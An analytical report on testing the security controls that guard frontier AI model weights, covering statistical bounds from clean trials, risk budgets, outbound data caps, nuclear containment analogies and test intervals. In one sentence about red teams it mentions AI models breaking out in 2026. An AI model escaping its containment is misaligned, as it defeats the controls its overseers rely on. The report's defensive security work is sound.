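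An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it in time, so the tester records when the forbidden act began, when the alarm went off, when a person first looked at it, and when that person cut off the access or reached the room. For intruders, the SL5 draft takes its response times from the rules for US intelligence facilities, which are 5 minutes where protected material lies open in the room and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers.

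The time limit for responding to a network alarm should depend on how fast the weights could leave. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry 100 gigabytes in 80 seconds, so a response within 15 minutes would come too late. Under a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, the same transfer would take decades, and almost none of the weights would have left by the next morning. The result of an alarm test therefore means little without the result of the cap test.

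The tester should report the slowest responses as well as the average. An average of four minutes could come from a day shift that responds in two minutes and a night shift that takes ten, and a thief may choose to act at night.

### Measuring before repairing

An as-found test examines a control in its everyday state, before anyone repairs or prepares it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Maintenance* (1998) gives inspectors guidance on "preconditioning", which means altering the condition of equipment before a test. At one plant, workers lubricated the stems of four valves before timing how fast they opened. At another, they inspected, cleaned and lubricated circuit breakers before what the procedure called as-found testing. The commission treated both as violations because nobody could then tell whether the equipment would have passed without that work.

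An email announcing next week's access review is the most likely thing to distort a test of access controls on model weights. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 accounts have access they should not have, and that administrators hear of the review and correct 38 of them. The tester finds the other two. The weights are safer, but the recorded fault rate is 0.2 per cent instead of 4. The developer will conclude that permissions rarely become outdated, and may wait longer before the next test. Similar faults will build up in that time because nobody has investigated what caused the first 40.

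Preconditioning can also happen by accident. In another of the NRC's cases, a single switch opened two valves at once. Every quarter, workers timed the first valve, closed both, and then timed the second, which had already moved once. If the second valve tended to stick after months of standing still, the test would never have detected it. A physical test of a data centre can go wrong in the same way. If a tester gets caught at the front entrance and goes on to the loading dock, the guards there will have just heard a warning from a colleague by radio. The result for the loading dock is then not as-found, and the dock needs to be tested on another day.

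Unlike a valve, a guard or an approver behaves very differently when a test is announced. As-found testing of people therefore requires secrecy, which nuclear plants mostly don't need when testing their machinery.

Some preparation for a test is legitimate. The NRC accepts preparation that protects people or equipment, provided the benefit outweighs what the test loses and the operator has evaluated and documented it beforehand. For example, one make of emergency diesel engine tended to collect water in its cylinders, which could wreck the engine on starting. Operators could clear the water before a limited number of starts each year, but had to make other starts without clearing it. Using decoys in place of real weights is a similar preparation. The tester should record it and check that the same rules apply to the decoy as to the real weights.

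Routine maintenance does not distort test results if the tests do not always come right after it. The NRC gives the example of a pump that workers vent every week and test at random times in between. A nightly program that removes unused permissions is likewise part of normal operation, but a tester who always checks at six in the morning, soon after it runs, sees the system when it has the fewest unused permissions.

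Repairs can start as soon as the tester has recorded the as-found result, and a second test should confirm that they worked. According to *800-53a*, before assessors issue the final report, they recheck any control that its owners changed during the assessment. The record needs both results because, in the NRC's terms, a test after maintenance provides a baseline for later comparison but does not show that the equipment would have worked throughout the interval before the test.

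### What a clean record proves

If a control fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it stops all n of a tester's attempts is (1 − p)^n. A control that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of stopping ten attempts in a row, so ten stopped attempts are weak evidence against a failure rate of that size. The same control has just under a 5 per cent chance of stopping 59 in a row.

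The usual way to turn this into a bound is to find the failure rate at which a clean run would have had a chance of exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley on what to conclude when an operation has not yet gone wrong.

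| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A year of clean monthly tests is therefore compatible with a control that fails one time in five. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, so a developer can ask for more confidence. At 99 per cent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.6/n after n clean trials, and a developer needs 459 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

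A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still show that a control fails less than 5 per cent of the time needs 93 trials, and has to choose that rule in advance. Planning 59 trials and adding 34 more if the control fails one of them gives a bad control a second chance to pass.

The bound depends on assumptions that security tests can easily violate. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 59 identical requests from one account to one piece of software amount to roughly a single trial, because the software will respond the same way each time. The requests have to vary in ways that might affect the result, such as the account, the copy of the weights, the building and the hour. The bound also assumes that the failure rate stayed the same throughout and that the trials are a random sample of the occasions on which the control has to work. Testing the guards only on weekday mornings,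 for example, shows only how they perform on weekday mornings. Attackers do not choose occasions at random, so the bound is much less informative about deliberate attacks than about ordinary faults.

The test must also detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. A test's coverage is the share of possible failures it can detect. If a test detects only half of them, 59 clean trials support a bound of about 10 per cent instead of 5. For n clean trials, the bound is about 3/n divided by the coverage, which the tester usually has to estimate.

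Testers don't need the rule of three when software can check every account. If the software finds no stale permissions among all 1,000 accounts, the number of detectable stale permissions that day is zero. The rule is for things that testers can only sample, such as guards, chips and responses to alarms. If 59 alarms at random times all bring a response within five minutes, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of alarms will bring one that quickly.

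People disagree about how to use the bound in later decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire when people base later decisions on it. Suppose a developer has tested its guards ten times and its data cap 300 times, all without a failure. The upper bounds on the failure rate are 26 per cent and 1 per cent. If the developer treats these bounds as the actual failure rates, it will spend its money on better guards, even though the guards passed every test and the obvious remedy is to test them more.

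Winkler and colleagues would instead start from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. They want the prior to include all the available information, such as how similar controls have performed elsewhere. Using a prior meant to express ignorance doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one, because different priors of this kind give conflicting results. After 59 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1.6 per cent, while the standard Jeffreys prior gives about 0.8. Their advice is sound for decisions about spending, but there is little public experience from which to build a prior for access to weights, and a developer eager to pass its own test could choose one that makes its controls look better. The bound leaves less room for that, so it seems the better figure to report,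 as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate of the failure rate.

### Risks that testing creates

Testing access controls can make the weights less secure. A test account that can request a copy of the weights is one more account for a thief to take over, and if it remains after the test, it is the kind of fault the test was meant to find. Each test account therefore needs a named owner, the least access that the test requires, and an expiry date that the system enforces. The next comparison of permissions should confirm that the account is gone.

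Alarms should stay on during an exercise. Switching them off to spare the night shift would prevent the tester from measuring the response and could let a real theft go unnoticed. Staff should treat each alarm as real until a member of a small informed group confirms that it belongs to the test. The confirmation has to follow a method agreed beforehand, because otherwise an intruder could claim to be a tester.

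Using decoys removes the largest risk, but someone could still pick the wrong file. Before each transfer, a second person should check the file's fingerprint against the decoy's. If a test needs the real storage system, for instance to confirm that the cap applies to it, the decoy goes into that system and the tester's account can read only the decoy there.

For penetration tests, *800-53a* calls for a scope that defines the environment and systems the testers may attack, the kind of attacker they imitate, their objective, their level of effort and the rules of engagement. The rules should also include a stopping point, for example as soon as a tester has shown that they could access real weights. A red team that uses AI agents needs technical barriers as well as written rules, given the break-outs by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026.

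The testers also keep a complete log that others can verify. After the test, the security staff compare it with their own records. Any action in the log that left no trace in those records is a gap in monitoring. The records may also show events that the testers did not cause, which could be the work of a real intruder during the test.

The plans, logs and final report of a test all describe how to get closer to the weights than anyone should. NIST's catalogue says the protection of such documents should match the sensitivity of the system they describe. For a frontier model, that means keeping them off the ordinary company network and giving them their own access list, and the next test should include that list.

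## How strict should the pass mark be, given what a theft would cause?

RAND gives two examples of a cap on outbound data, and one is about 170 times the other. The smaller allows 3.5 gigabytes a year, and the larger allows 600 gigabytes if every account uses its full quota. A tester can find out whether a device enforces either cap, but not which cap is strict enough. That depends on how much harm a theft would cause and how much of that harm people are prepared to risk.

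An acceptance limit is the result a control must reach to count as working. Developers can base this limit on the consequences of a theft by requiring a higher security level for a more dangerous model, by calculating the highest acceptable probability of theft, or by limiting how much data can physically leave. Published safety policies mostly use security levels, which are the hardest of the three to test against.

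### Higher levels for more dangerous models

A tiered policy requires a certain level of security for a model's weights once the model can do a certain dangerous thing. Google DeepMind, for example, argues that a thief could use some models to build even more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society, and recommends stronger security for those models. Tiers are attractive because the developer only has to rank its models by danger and match them to levels of protection, without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

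The weakness of using a security level as a pass mark is that it describes protection without specifying a measurable result. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wants it to be "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights of its riskier models. One reader may take that to mean a chance of one in ten, and another one in ten thousand. If a red team tries once and fails, both readers can say the company has met its standard.

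To turn a level into a pass mark, the developer has to specify an attack and a result. For instance, it could require that ten professionals with an employee's login, six months and a million euros extract no more than 1 per cent of a decoy. This test is clear, but the whole six months count as one trial. One clean trial is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent, and two with up to 78 per cent, by the formula behind the rule of three.

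Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria. Three bear directly on acceptance limits for weight security: whether each capability threshold comes with a security standard in words, whether it comes with one in numbers, and whether the developer has shown in advance that its planned measures would meet the standard.

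| Developer | Standard in words | Standard in numbers | Proof that measures suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 25% |
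| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored zero for a numerical limit. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent for citing RAND's security levels and tying them to capability thresholds. That seems generous, because RAND says only that a level "likely" stops a class of attacker and gives no rate that a tester could check. OpenAI scored low even for a standard stated in words, because it declined to say how much security would be enough.

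The triggers are often vague too. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many policies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount. A developer can therefore dispute both whether a model needs the higher level and whether the model has it.

The scores measure the companies' written policies, not their behavior, and a developer may have a limit that it hasn't published. Some scores are also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But a company can easily change an unpublished limit. One week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a model that required ASL-3, it narrowed the range of insider threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance would make such changes easier to see.

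### A budget for the probability of theft

A risk budget starts with the loss that people would tolerate on average each year, and divides it by the loss from one theft:

allowed probability of theft per year = tolerable expected loss per year ÷ loss from one theft

If society tolerates an expected loss of $1 million a year from thefts and each one would cost $10 billion, the allowed probability of a theft is 1 in 10,000 a year.

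None of the twelve developers has published both numbers, and all scored zero for a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. At least three, including Magic, have partly quantified the harm they want to prevent. xAI names more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI names thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With the same $1 million budget, a loss of $1 billion would allow an annual theft probability of 1 in 1,000, and a loss of $300 billion would allow 1 in 300,000.

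Those figures describe catastrophes, but a theft wouldn't necessarily cause one. The thief may be caught, may only want to sell a cheaper chatbot, or may be unable to run the model. If one theft in ten caused $100 billion of damage and the rest did no harm, the figure to use would be the average loss per theft, $10 billion.

The limit also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that counted only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, which RAND put at $78 million, would accept a 1 in 78 chance of theft each year. Counting a $10 billion loss to the public makes the limit 128 times stricter. A developer that sets its own limit has a financial reason to leave out the public's losses.

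The annual limit then has to cover every attack in the year. If a developer expects ten serious attempts a year, each can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 trials with no successful attack, by the rule of three. At one trial an hour, nonstop, they would take 34 years, and the controls, the model and the attackers would all have changed long before then.

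Testing can still show that a control misses the limit. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 trials would be about 1 per cent. A single failure in 1,000 trials is therefore strong evidence that the control is not good enough, and the developer should not discount it because the control held in the other 999.

Independent layers of protection make the limit much easier to support, because a theft succeeds only if every layer fails, so the layers' failure rates multiply. The next table shows the highest failure rate each layer can have for the combined rate to be 1 in 100,000, using the numbers of layers that RAND asks for at the higher security levels.

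| Independent layers | Allowed failure rate of each | Clean trials of each | Trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 300,000 |
| 2 (SL3) | 1 in 316 | 946 | 1,892 |
| 4 (SL4) | 1 in 18 | 52 | 208 |
| 8 (SL5) | 1 in 4 | 12 | 96 |

(Each row gives 95 per cent confidence in each layer separately. Confidence in all of them at once takes somewhat more trials.)

The manageable totals in the lower rows depend entirely on the layers being independent. Suppose in one attempt out of 1,000 the thief has the help of an administrator who can switch off all eight layers. The probability of theft is then at least 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a hundred times the limit, even if every layer passes its own tests. Ruling out such a shared weakness by testing would again take 300,000 trials. The developer does better to search the design for anything that could defeat several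 layers together, such as a common administrator, supplier or key store.

Some software can be checked by proof instead of by counting trials. Amazon's framework describes formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program does what its specification requires. A proof covers every input in the specification, not just those somebody tried in a test, and Stelling and colleagues think the method could show in advance that security measures are sufficient. But it can't be applied to human guards, and it doesn't help if the specification leaves out the route a thief takes.

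The risk budget is therefore more useful for designing protection than for passing or failing it. A developer can use it to see that one layer will never be enough, or that a proposed saving would use up the whole year's allowance of risk. As a pass mark, it works for a single layer with a fairly modest target. For the whole system, tests can show that the risk exceeds the budget but can rarely show that it stays within it.

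### How nuclear plants limit leakage

Nuclear regulators partly solved a similar problem by limiting an amount instead of a probability. A reactor's containment is the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. No containment is perfectly tight, so US rules set a maximum leakage rate for each plant.

Siting rules limit the radiation dose that someone near a nuclear plant could receive after a severe accident, and engineers work back from that limit to a permitted leak rate for the containment. They estimate how much radioactive material would be in the air inside the containment and how large a dose a neighbour would receive per unit that escaped. Dividing the dose limit by the dose per unit gives the amount that may escape. The arithmetic resembles that of the risk budget, but the result is a quantity that instruments can measure. *Regulatory Effectiveness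 Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* (Kauffman, 2002), a review for the NRC, gives typical limits of 0.1 per cent of the containment's air per day for pressurised-water reactors and 1 per cent for boiling-water reactors.

The test rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 50*, which as of 26 August 2026 still offers plants two options. Under Option A, which sets detailed requirements, workers pressurise the containment and measure the total leakage. This must be below 75 per cent of the maximum allowed, so a plant can fail while still within its safety limit. The combined leakage through seals, valves and other openings, which workers test one by one, must be below 60 per cent of the maximum. A second measurement checks the instruments and must agree with the main test to within 25 per cent of the maximum.

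The rules also bar workers from improving the as-found result. Between the pre-test inspection and the total leakage test, workers may not repair or adjust anything, and they must close the valves in the normal way without tightening them afterwards.

Option A also sets the test intervals. A plant measures its total leakage three times in roughly ten years. It tests seals and valves at least every two years and air locks every six months. If someone opens an air lock while the containment has to be tight, the plant must also test it within three days. If two total leakage tests in a row fail, the plant must repeat the test at every refuelling shutdown or about every 18 months, whichever comes first, until two in a row pass.

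Option B, which the NRC added in 1995, lets a plant with good results test less often. The interval could rise to ten years for the total leakage test and most seals, and to five years for most valves. The savings were large because a total leakage test cost about $1.89 million and kept the plant shut down for several days. By 2002 every operating US plant had adopted at least part of Option B. The intervals have grown since. In 2023 the NRC endorsed a newer industry guide for Option B, and PRIA's *Nuclear Firm Backs Off Delay for Big Leak Test* (2026), a summary of an official notice, mentions a leak test that the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania carries out every 15 years. The operator had asked for more time but withdrew that part of its request.

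The case for testing less often rested on studies of risk as well as good test results. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s had found that most of the danger came from accidents that broke or bypassed the containment, and that ordinary leakage added little. One of them concluded that raising the leakage limit by a factor of 10 to 100 would increase the risk only marginally. The tests of total leakage rarely found a significant leak, and the cheaper tests of individual openings caught 99 per cent of the leaks on record. The NRC kept the leakage limits and lengthened the intervals between tests. Kauffman judged the change a success, but noted that a damaged containment would probably go unnoticed for longer, and that the evidence of safety came from risk models and very limited data on failures.

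A developer can copy much of this for model weights. It can work back from a tolerable harm to a measurable amount, set the pass mark below the real limit, and test more often after repeated failures. The reward for good results transfers less well, because past results are a much weaker guide to future performance when thieves are trying to beat the control than when seals and valves are wearing out independently of the test schedule.

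### A cap on outgoing data

A theft of weights can be measured by the amount of data taken. The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Copying out a 1-terabyte model takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second and about a year at 32 kilobytes per second.

The draft SL5 standard does not choose a rate. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers should set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect, so that a theft becomes infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and they list the specific thresholds among their open questions. The acceptable time depends on what a theft would cause. Weights need protection for as long as they would give a thief a dangerous capability not available elsewhere. If free models are likely to catch up in two years, the cap needs to delay a theft by at least that long.

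Dividing the full file size by three years gives 10.6 kilobytes per second, which is far too lenient a pass mark. As RAND warned, a thief can round the weights to 4 bits and may need only a quarter of them. For a model stored at 16 bits, these two reductions together cut the amount of data to steal by a factor of 16, somewhat more than RAND's minimum of ten. The next table applies them one at a time, along with a safety margin like the one for containments and a division of the limit among several exits.

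| Assumption added | Allowed rate |
|---|---|
| the full terabyte must take three years to leave | 10.6 kB per second |
| the thief rounds the weights from 16 bits to 4 | 2.6 kB per second |
| a quarter of the model is worth stealing | 660 bytes per second |
| the pass mark is 75 per cent of the limit | 495 bytes per second |
| four exits share the total equally | 124 bytes per second each |

The last figure is about 450 kilobytes an hour, close to RAND's stricter example of 400. The match is partly luck, because the three years and the four exits are only illustrations. But fairly ordinary assumptions about what a thief would do lead to a cap about as low as RAND's, which looks extreme for a terabyte file.

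The SL5 draft lets a developer keep weights at several sites, each with its own isolated network and its own cap on how much data can leave. A thief with access to four sites could take a different quarter of the file from each and put the pieces together. The developer therefore has to set one total cap for all copies of a model and divide it among the sites, and the tester has to add up what leaves every site.

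A cap has a great advantage over a probability as a pass mark because a tester can measure it directly. No more than 43 megabytes of decoy data should get out per day through all exits combined. The cap also limits theft through channels that nobody has thought of, as long as they run through the capped connection. A thief can hide pieces of the weights in harmless-looking answers, but the hidden data still count towards the total. Even if an alarm takes a month to expose the thief, less than 3 per cent of the useful part of the model will have got out.

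The cap's drawback is that legitimate data count toward it too. At about six bytes a word, 43 megabytes a day is around 7 million words, or 7,000 words for each of a thousand researchers. A public service with ten million customers who each read a thousand words a day would send out 60 gigabytes, about 1,400 times the limit. One day of that traffic is also nearly the size of the smallest useful copy in this example, so it would be large enough to hide the whole theft.

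Thiergart and colleagues accept that a developer needs other controls if legitimate output is not much smaller than the weights. They mainly consider a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models may be worth more inside the company than as a product. They suggest that such a company could save bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model carry it out. These measures help little when a model serves millions of customers. For a model sold to the public, a strict cap can protect training clusters, research systems and backups, but the servers that answer customers need a looser cap and stronger protection of other kinds.

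The cap also works only while it is in place and nobody carries the weights out on a drive. A developer that relies on a cap still needs a probability limit for the ways the cap could fail, such as an engineer raising it without approval. It can use the risk budget for those failures.

### Disputed harm, stolen copies and false precision

Critics can object that nobody knows what a theft would cost, so any limit based on the cost is arbitrary. The cost is uncertain, and the average can depend mostly on a very unlikely outcome. Suppose a theft has a 90 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, a 9 per cent chance of causing $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion. The average is about $11 billion, and $10 billion of it comes from the least likely case, which is also the one people disagree about most.

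The disagreement has a fairly small effect on the limit. A sceptic who thinks the trillion-dollar case is ten times less likely would estimate the average harm at about $2 billion, and so set a limit five to six times looser. With two independent layers of protection, each could then fail a little over twice as often. The developer would need less testing but much the same kind of protection. The data cap depends even less on the dollar estimate, because setting it requires only a judgement of how long the weights will stay dangerous.

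Stelling and colleagues point out that companies without an explicit risk tolerance still set one implicitly when they choose their protections. A developer that believes a theft would cost $10 billion, and that its security leaves a 1 per cent chance of one each year, is accepting an expected loss of $100 million a year. If it finds that too high, it can spend more on security or explain why it overestimated the harm.

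Another objection is that stealing weights differs from leaking radioactive gas. The gas thins out as it spreads and decays with time, and a leak half as large does roughly half the harm. A stolen copy of the weights stays as good as the original, further copies cost almost nothing, and pieces taken over several years can be combined.

This is a reason to set the limit differently, but not to drop it. The harm depends on whether a thief collects enough of the weights to build something useful, so a limit that keeps the total below that amount prevents most of the harm. But the developer has to count everything that could have leaked over the model's whole life, including from later versions if they share most of their weights. If the limit reset every year, a thief could collect the rest over several years. The developer should also recalculate the limit when someone finds a better way to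 compress models, since the smallest useful copy will have shrunk.

The most serious objection is that an exact number can distract from the larger risks. For decades, plants spent heavily on containment tests that measured leakage to a fraction of a per cent, while most of the danger lay in accidents that would break or bypass the containment. A developer could make the same mistake by checking its data cap to the byte and neglecting the drives that employees carry out of the building.

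The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made two proposals about fixed limits on 1 July 2026. One would let plants justify alternatives to fixed numerical limits, many of which reflect what engineers knew when the rules were written, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The other would drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely more on explicit limits, because officials found the principle open-ended and subjective. Neither proposal was final in July. The two are compatible if a numerical limit is the default and anyone who wants a different one must provide evidence for it.

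That would suit model weights too. The inputs are rough, so a developer should round the result to the nearest factor of ten and publish the assumptions alongside it, as far as it can without helping a thief. A statement such as "about 1 in 10,000 a year, if a theft costs around $10 billion and we face ten serious attempts" is imprecise, but it gives outsiders much more to dispute than "highly unlikely" does, because they can question each part.

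## How often should controls be tested for faults that arise by themselves?

A control that meets its acceptance limit today can stop working next week even if nobody attacks it. Stale permissions, mistyped firewall rules and dead alarm batteries are silent faults, which last until a test finds them because they inconvenience nobody. Staff complain when a system refuses them access they need, but hardly anyone reports having access they should have lost.

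### How long a silent fault lasts

Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and somebody tests the control every τ years and repairs it at once. A fault is as likely to begin late in the interval as early, so on average it lasts half an interval. With λ faults a year,

share of time the control stands open ≈ λτ/2.

If a control fails about once in ten years (λ = 0.1), it will be open about 5 per cent of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. The formula slightly overestimates this share, because a control that is already open cannot fail again. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), which gives 4.8 per cent for yearly tests.

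Engineers use this formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which sit idle until something goes wrong. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, a "proof test" is a scheduled test for hidden faults, and a "demand" is an occasion when the equipment has to work. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, takes the formula from the standard and attaches two conditions. Repairs must be quick compared with the test interval, and demands must occur at most once a year and at most twice per test interval.

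Access controls may meet neither condition. A demand on an access control is an attempted theft, and a developer may expect ten serious attempts a year. The formula still gives the share of time the control is open, but one successful attempt is enough to lose the weights, so the developer also needs to know how often a thief will find the fault before the tester does. The last column of the table assumes that thieves try this control ten times a year, at random times.

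| Test interval | Share of time open (λ = 0.1) | Faults that a thief meets before the tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 90% |
| 3 months | 1.25% | 63% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 32% |
| 1 week | 0.1% | 9% |

With yearly tests, someone attempting access will usually find the fault before the tester does. A control that is open 5 per cent of the time seems tolerable only if attempts are much rarer than this.

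Slow repairs add to the open time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes repair time in the formula, so the open time for a hidden fault is λ × (τ/2 + repair time). If a developer tests every three days, a fault goes undiscovered for a day and a half on average. If the repair then takes two weeks, switching to daily tests shortens the total only from 15.5 days to 14.5, so the developer would gain more by repairing faster.

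### Many accounts and several layers

The rate λ has to describe the whole control. Suppose 1,000 accounts can reach some part of the storage, and each goes stale at a rate of 0.1 a year. With monthly tests, each account is stale only 0.4 per cent of the time. Across all the accounts, though, 100 go stale each year, four are stale at any moment on average, and at least one is stale 88 per cent of the time. To reduce that last figure to 5 per cent, the company would have to test about every nine hours.

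With 100 accounts instead of 1,000, monthly tests leave at least one account stale 32 per cent of the time. Cutting the number of people with access, which some of RAND's interviewees thought essential, therefore also makes testing easier.

Layers that back each other up have the opposite effect, since a thief needs all of them to be open at once. Take two layers with λ = 0.1 each, both tested on the same day every year. Each is faulty about 5 per cent of the time. Both are faulty at once about 0.33 per cent of the time, which is more than the 0.25 per cent obtained by multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent, because both are most likely to be faulty just before the test. Testing them six months apart lowers the figure to about 0.21 per cent. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, include such staggered tests among their extensions of the simple formula.

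Staggering does little about faults that open both layers at once, such as a bad update to software they share. The 61508 Association's formula for a pair has a separate term for these faults. If one fault in ten disables both layers and yearly tests find it, the pair is open for another 0.5 per cent of the time (a tenth of 5 per cent). That is more than the total time it is open because separate faults happen to overlap.

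### Faults that the routine test misses

The discussion so far has assumed that the test finds every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption "overly optimistic" for many industrial uses, because a complete test would often disturb a running process, which can be impractical or dangerous. Tests of the controls on weights have a similar limit, since nobody should send the real file out of the building to see whether the controls stop it.

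Coverage, the share of possible faults that a test can detect, splits the open time into two parts. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial controls, writes the sum out for a single component. With coverage C, a routine test every τ years and a deep review every T years, it becomes

share of time open ≈ C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2.

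Suppose monthly tests detect 80 per cent of faults, and the rest remain until a deep review every three years. With λ = 0.1, the detectable faults leave the control open 0.33 per cent of the time and the others 3 per cent. The total is about 3.3 per cent, eight times what it would be if the monthly tests detected every fault, and nine-tenths of it comes from the faults they miss.

| Change to the programme | Share of time open |
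|---|---|
| none: monthly tests, 80% coverage, deep review every 3 years | 3.3% |
| weekly tests instead of monthly | 3.1% |
| deep review every year | 1.3% |
| coverage raised to 95% | 1.1% |

Quadrupling the number of routine tests hardly helps, so a developer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on a better test or an earlier deep review. A better test of a list of permissions, for example, could add the backup servers to the comparison.

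Without any deep review the result is far worse, because a fault that no test can detect stays until somebody replaces the whole system. Yokogawa's version of the formula therefore sets T to the lifetime of the equipment. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) covers the general case of a mixed programme, with partial tests at any chosen times and a full test at the end of the cycle. It doesn't account for equipment that passes its tests and still fails when needed, which SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) puts in a separate category called "test independent failures". A guard who responds well in every drill but freezes during a real break-in would be an example.

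### The cheapest interval

Testing more often always shortens the open time in these formulas, so something else has to set a lower limit on the interval. Usually it is cost. Let k be the cost of one test and h the expected loss for each year the control stands open. If a theft would cost $10 billion, and a thief would get past the remaining layers with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a year with this control open, then h is $10 million. The yearly cost is

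k/τ + λhτ/2.

The first term is what the developer spends on tests and the second is the expected loss. Their product doesn't depend on τ, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

τ = √(2k/(λh)).

With k = $50,000, λ = 0.1 and h = $10 million, the cheapest interval is 0.32 years, or about 3.8 months. The developer then spends about $158,000 a year on tests and expects to lose the same amount, for a total of $316,000. The total would be $550,000 with yearly tests and $642,000 with monthly tests.

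Because of the square root, a loss 100 times as large shortens the interval only tenfold. At h = $1 billion, the interval is about 11.5 days. Halving it would add more to testing costs than it would save in expected theft losses. As with the risk budget, leaving out the public's losses makes h too small and the interval too long.

The expected loss at the cheapest interval can also exceed the risk budget. At 11.5 days and h = $1 billion, the expected loss is $1.6 million a year. If society tolerates only $1 million a year, the developer has to test about once a week, even though this costs more overall.

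A cheaper test shortens the cheapest interval between tests, as a larger loss does. If software can do a team's $50,000 test for $50, the cheapest interval in the original example falls from 3.8 months to less than four days. Real intervals probably vary more because of differences in the price of a test than because of differences in danger.

Each test can also cause harm. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) warns that testing safety equipment too often makes human error more likely. A tester may forget to switch an alarm back on or to delete a test account. If the next test would catch the mistake, frequent testing at least means it is caught sooner. But suppose one test in 100 leaves a fault that later routine tests can't detect. Monthly testing would then add 0.12 hidden faults a year, more than the 0.1 that arise by themselves. Having a second person check after every test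 is a small burden by comparison.

### Where the fault rate could come from

The value λ = 0.1 is an illustration, and there seems to be no public figure for how often permissions to model weights go stale or somebody misconfigures an outbound data cap. Each developer has to estimate its own rates, and the best evidence is its as-found results. In the earlier example of 40 faulty accounts among 1,000, if administrators last corrected every account a year ago, the estimated rate is about 0.04 faults per account per year. If they fix all but two of the 40 before the test, the estimate falls to 0.002, and the calculated cheapest interval is four and a half times too long.

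*An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) deals with systems where an inspection reveals only whether at least one failure has occurred since the last inspection, not how many. If p is the share of inspections that find a fault and τ is the time between inspections, the failure rate is −ln(1 − p)/τ. An alarm found dead at 3 of 12 quarterly tests has p = 0.25, so it fails about 1.15 times per year of working time. Dividing three faults by three years would give 1.0 per year, which is too low because the alarm could not fail again while it was dead.

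A clean record is weak evidence that a fault is rare. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year without a fault in one alarm is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to three faults a year. Supporting a rate below 0.1 a year takes 30 clean years, or one clean year for 30 similar alarms. Pooling alarms is reasonable if they share a design and a maintenance crew. A developer that wants to test less often after good results, as nuclear plants were allowed to do with their leakage tests, will probably need more data than a single control can supply.

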